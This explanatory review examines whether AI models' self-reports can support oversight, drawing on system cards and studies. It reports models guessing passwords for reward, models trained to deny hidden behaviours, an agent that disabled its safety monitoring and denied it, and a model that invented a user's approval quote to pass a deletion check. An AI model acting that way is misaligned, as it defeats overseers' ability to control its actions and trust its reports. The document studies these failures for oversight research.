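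Separating the reporter from the model can also lose information. Li and colleagues had the original GPT-4.1 carry out the secret tasks and then questioned the fine-tuned version about the transcripts. The fine-tuned version detected secret goals slightly less well, revealed fewer of the details, and was easier to mislead with an innocent cover story than when it had done the tasks itself.

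## What can a model's self-reports contribute to oversight?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Anthropic had been encouraging a model to guess passwords. Some training tasks opened on a login screen without supplying the login details, and guessing common ones could help a model earn its reward. Staff found the problem through manual review fairly early in the training run. When Anthropic then tested for the habit, all its production models tried to guess login details in every run.

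An overseer, meaning anyone responsible for checking a model's behaviour, would like the model to report such a habit before anyone thinks to test for it. Some models can give this kind of early warning. Vaugrante and colleagues trained models only on wrong answers to trivia questions, and the models then rated themselves as harmful, which few people would have guessed from the data.

Overseers would like to forecast a training run's side effects before it starts, but models are currently a poor source of such forecasts. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, models did slightly worse than chance at predicting what their own fine-tuning would do, and a simple formula did much better.

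Overseers would like a warning when training weakens a safety behaviour. Vaugrante and colleagues found that a model can give a correct warning after one stage of training and false reassurance after the next. They asked models what they would prefer in situations such as one where their actions might cause harm as a side effect, and scored the choices from 0 (always harmless) to 1 (always harmful). The average score was 0 for the original models, 0.92 after training on wrong trivia answers, and 0.09 after corrective training. But the corrected models' responses were still far more harmful than the original models', so an overseer who relied on the stated preferences would have wrongly concluded that the correction had worked.

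### Three ways a report can fail

Suppose a model guesses passwords but reports that it doesn't. It may have no information about the habit, in which case more questioning won't help. The information may be in its network but unable to reach its answers. Or the model may be able to report the information but misstate it, which would also give the overseer a reason to distrust its other answers.

| What the overseer finds | Most likely failure |
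|---|---|
| No rewording, probe or reporting adapter brings out the habit | The model does not know |
| A probe or adapter brings it out, but the model's ordinary answers miss it whatever the incentives | The model knows but cannot say |
| The model mentions the habit in its reasoning and denies it in its answer, or its answer changes with the incentives | The model misstates what it knows |

It is hard to prove that a model lacks some piece of information, because a better method might have brought it out. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, think it is probably possible to train a model that has bad goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest. They questioned a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score a model's answers. It answered yes when asked whether it had a "hidden objective"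 and no when asked whether it had a "secret objective". The original Llama, without this training, gave the same two answers, so the "yes" isn't evidence of self-knowledge. The trained model's "no" could reflect ignorance or concealment, because those researchers had also trained it to hide its aim.

Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter, which was trained on other models, got models to correctly describe learned behaviors they had not previously reported. Missing information is therefore an unlikely explanation for the earlier failure to report. But the result doesn't show that the models were unable to report the behaviors without the adapter, because many had been trained not to disclose them and the adapter may have overcome that training.

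Cooney and colleagues built thirteen models to be clear cases of misstatement. Each model reasons openly about a hidden behaviour, then denies it in its answer. One has learned to believe that the user is a woman. When the user asks it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine forms. When the user asks whether it knows their gender, it reasons that it does but answers that it has no information.

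The training examples included this reasoning, so a model might only be repeating it. To test this, the researchers gave the models new tasks in which the belief mattered but the question didn't ask about it. The models built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the learned belief in 78% of cases. This is good evidence that the denials are misstatements, but researchers can't collect it from a model that conceals its knowledge everywhere, so they couldn't distinguish that model from one that didn't know.

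Lie detectors might help with such models. Cooney and colleagues tested four, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed as honest (chance is 0.5). Three of the detectors use a model's internal activity or the probabilities of its answers. These three had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt told models to lie, but scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. The fourth, a language model that reads the tested model's reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the lie. Models may also learn to keep signs of lying out of their reasoning. Mythos 5.1 can control what it writes in its reasoning better than most earlier Claude models can, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that it will be harder to monitor.

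Researchers can also look for misstatement by changing how much an answer incriminates the model. Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations would make them misbehave more, and the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.22, compared with 0.04 when they asked for a rate. The models therefore showed more self-knowledge when they didn't have to state an incriminating number. But comparing two situations may be easier, and the models' answers about AI agents in general also matched their behaviour better than their direct self-reports did. The researchers also used a survey method that asks only how many statements apply to the respondent, which hides the ones the respondent is admitting to. It revealed no concealed knowledge, although it was sensitive enough to have found some.

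False reports about completed work are easier to detect because an overseer can compare them with a log, although the log can't show why the model made a false report. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then denied it.

The purpose a false statement served can help show whether a model was deceptive or confused. Anthropic describes a case in which Fable 5.1 needed a user's approval to delete something and got past the check by supplying a quotation the user had never written. In another case, the model was counting unanswered alerts, claimed that a user had told it "well done Claude!", and reset the count. The invented praise had no obvious use and looks more like confusion. OpenAI likewise attributes most of the errors in its model's confessions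 to honest confusion.

### What an admission or a denial is worth

Even if reports are usually right, most admissions can be false when the behaviour is rare. In an invented example, an overseer questions 1,000 models, 50 of which have a hidden behaviour. Suppose 60% of the models with the behaviour admit to it, and 5% of those without it falsely do so.

| | Admits it | Denies it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
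| Has the behaviour | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Does not have it | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 77.5 | 922.5 | 1,000 |

The chance that an admission is right is

30 / (30 + 47.5) = 39%

and the chance that a model has the behaviour despite denying it is

20 / (20 + 902.5) = 2.2%

Before asking, the overseer knew there was a 5% chance that any given model had the behaviour. An admission raises that chance almost eightfold, while a denial only cuts it by a little more than half.

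The admissions would still save a lot of work. The overseer could find 30 of the 50 models that have the behaviour by closely testing only the 77 or 78 that admit it. Testing the same number at random would find about four. But the other 20 would be among the models that denied the behaviour, and they might include the most dangerous ones, since a model hiding something on purpose is more likely to deny it.

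The false-alarm rate mostly affects how much an admission can be trusted. If the rate were 20% instead of 5%, an admission would be right only 14% of the time, but a denial would still leave a risk of about 2.6%. Real rates vary this much between models. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models 40 questions about each of four habits they had not learned. Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to a habit on 17.5 to 20% of the questions, and two Qwen models did so on 0 to 2.5%. These rates are per question, so an overseer who asks many questions and counts any "yes" as an admission will get more false alarms than the figures suggest.

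A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's mistakes. Suppose the overseer gives the models that admitted the behaviour such a test, with the same error rates. It would flag 18 of the 30 that have the behaviour and about two of the others, so a model flagged by both checks would have an 88% chance of having it. Asking the same model again wouldn't help nearly as much, because whatever caused the first false admission would probably cause another.

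How often an admission is true also depends on how rare the behaviour is, which an overseer usually doesn't know. If only one model in 1,000 had the behaviour, about 1% of admissions would be true.

### Self-report and other ways of checking a model

| Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | Very little, unless the developer first trains an adapter | Behaviour the model doesn't know about, can't describe or denies |
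| Behavioural tests | Building realistic situations and running them many times | Rare behaviour and situations nobody tested |
| Interpretability (studying the network's internal activity) | Access to the weights, and expert work | Anything researchers don't look for or can't recognise |
| Asking about AI agents in general | Very little | Anything peculiar to the model |

An AI agent investigated Shenoy and colleagues' 56 models with hidden behaviours. It identified the behaviour in 59% of cases with the introspection adapter and in 44% with the best tool for examining the network's internal activity. The adapter's lead over the best tool that doesn't examine internal activity was much smaller.

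The adapter takes substantial resources to develop but few to use on each new model. It is better at reporting what fine-tuning has changed than what was there before. In a test with two habits, models described a habit correctly in 22 to 26% of answers if they had acquired it after the researchers trained the adapter, and in 8 to 10% if the model used to train the adapter already had it. An adapter could therefore miss a fault that all of a developer's models share.

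Behavioural tests don't depend on how accurately or fully a model reports on itself, but their results may not carry over to other situations. Blandfort and Pawar measured models' behaviour in new scenarios that another model had written from descriptions of the original evaluations. This was the most expensive of their fifteen methods, and the results had an average correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour in those evaluations. The correlation was much higher, at 0.56, for the evaluation of harmful behaviour by AI agents.

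Tests also leave gaps. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit has relatively little coverage of very long tasks and situations with several agents, and that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterise. Outside evaluators caught some recent misbehaviour by its models that its own evaluations had not caught. OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) a few days after publishing it, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

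Interpretability can reveal information that a model doesn't report. Anthropic's analyses of Mythos 5.1 found signs that the model sometimes detected a test without reporting it and sometimes internally registered that it was making something up. But the lie detectors did poorly on trained models, so a signal found in one kind of case may be much weaker in another.

In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, asking how AI agents in general would behave predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as asking the model about itself, and it takes no more effort. When direct measurement is impossible, they recommend using this general question or the measured behaviour of a similar model. The main reason to keep asking for self-reports is that they could in principle reveal a habit peculiar to one model, which neither alternative would.

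### How developers use models' reports now

Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 relies on behavioural tests, interpretability, reviews of training data and monitoring of the model in use. The list of methods doesn't include asking the model about its own tendencies. Anthropic does have a Claude model review the assessment before publication, and one of its earlier system cards also contains such a review.

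The reviewer was an older model, Mythos 5. Anthropic gave it a near-final draft and access to many of the company's internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. Mythos 5 called the draft accurate but noted omissions, including some known gaps in the tests and two incidents that staff had grouped with one described in the draft. Anthropic agreed with its broad conclusions and published explanations for the omissions.

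The reviewer is a different model comparing documents, so it needs no self-knowledge, and people can check its claims against the same documents. But Mythos 5.1 would have been a less suitable reviewer, because it graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

Anthropic questions its models about themselves mainly to assess their welfare. An automated interviewer held about 25 conversations with Mythos 5.1 on each of 41 questions about its situation. In 93.9% of its responses, the model warned that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to give this warning from text about how training can distort self-reports, and doesn't think it comes from advanced self-awareness. In three longer interviews, Anthropic showed the model a draft of the system card section on these results. Each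 time, the model objected to the argument that its concern was not evidence that training had shaped its reports. But a model trained on text about the problem would probably give the warning whether or not its own reports were distorted, so overseers can't use the warning to judge how far to discount those reports.

Anthropic also asked the model a fixed set of 41 questions at regular intervals during the later part of training, on topics such as its values, autonomy and moral status. The model's views settled early and then changed little. The same routine could include questions about learned habits. For example, Anthropic could ask each version what it does when a task requires a password it doesn't have, and compare the answers with its behaviour. If the answers changed when the behaviour did, a later change in the answers would be a reason to run more tests.

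### The case for and against asking

The best argument for self-reports is that an admission can be useful even if the overseer doesn't trust it. If a model says "I try common passwords when I can't log in", an engineer can test that the same day. If the test confirms the habit, it doesn't matter whether the model knew about it or guessed. An overseer can also ask about situations that can't be tested, such as a month-long project involving hundreds of agents, but then has to rely on the model's accuracy, which is generally poor for predictions about its own behaviour.

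The errors also tend to make the model look better than it is, so Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's statement that it would not do something should not count as reassurance.

Training could make this worse. A developer that retrains a model whenever it admits to a fault may remove the admission but leave the fault. Two of Shenoy and colleagues' test models kept their habits but never admitted them under direct questioning, which shows that this is possible. Training can also encourage admissions, as it did in Li and colleagues' work, but the developer then has to check that it hasn't made false admissions more common.

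Developers want to correct whatever a model's report reveals, but each correction can also influence what the model reports later. They can reduce this effect by correcting the behaviour without training on the model's answers to the overseer's questions, and by keeping some questions out of training altogether. Some of the effect would remain, because training on other conversations can also change how a model describes itself.

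### When to rely on a report

The evidence an overseer needs depends on the decision. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors, and both apply equally well to self-reports. The weaker is that they will be one useful tool among many in an investigation, which requires only that they do better than chance without using too many resources. The stronger is that they will support claims such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has this goal". Cooney and colleagues consider the stronger hope far out of reach for current lie detectors. Self-reports are no closer to it, since a model can hold false beliefs about itself.

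An overseer can use a model's self-report to decide what to test next if the report is specific enough to check. It helps to ask the same questions of a model that lacks the suspected behaviour. If both models give the same answer, as the two versions of Llama did, the answer is not a useful lead.

Relying on a report without checking it requires much more:

1. The overseer has measured how often such reports miss the behaviour and how often they raise false alarms, using the same questions on similar models with and without it. Some of these models should have had a reason to conceal it.
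2. The reports predict the model's behaviour better than its answers about AI agents in general, and better than the measured behaviour of similar models.
3. The model has had no further training since those measurements. If it has, the overseer needs to repeat them.

No published self-report method clearly meets all these conditions for the behaviours that worry overseers most. Until one does, a model's denial is not a good reason to skip a test the overseer would otherwise run.
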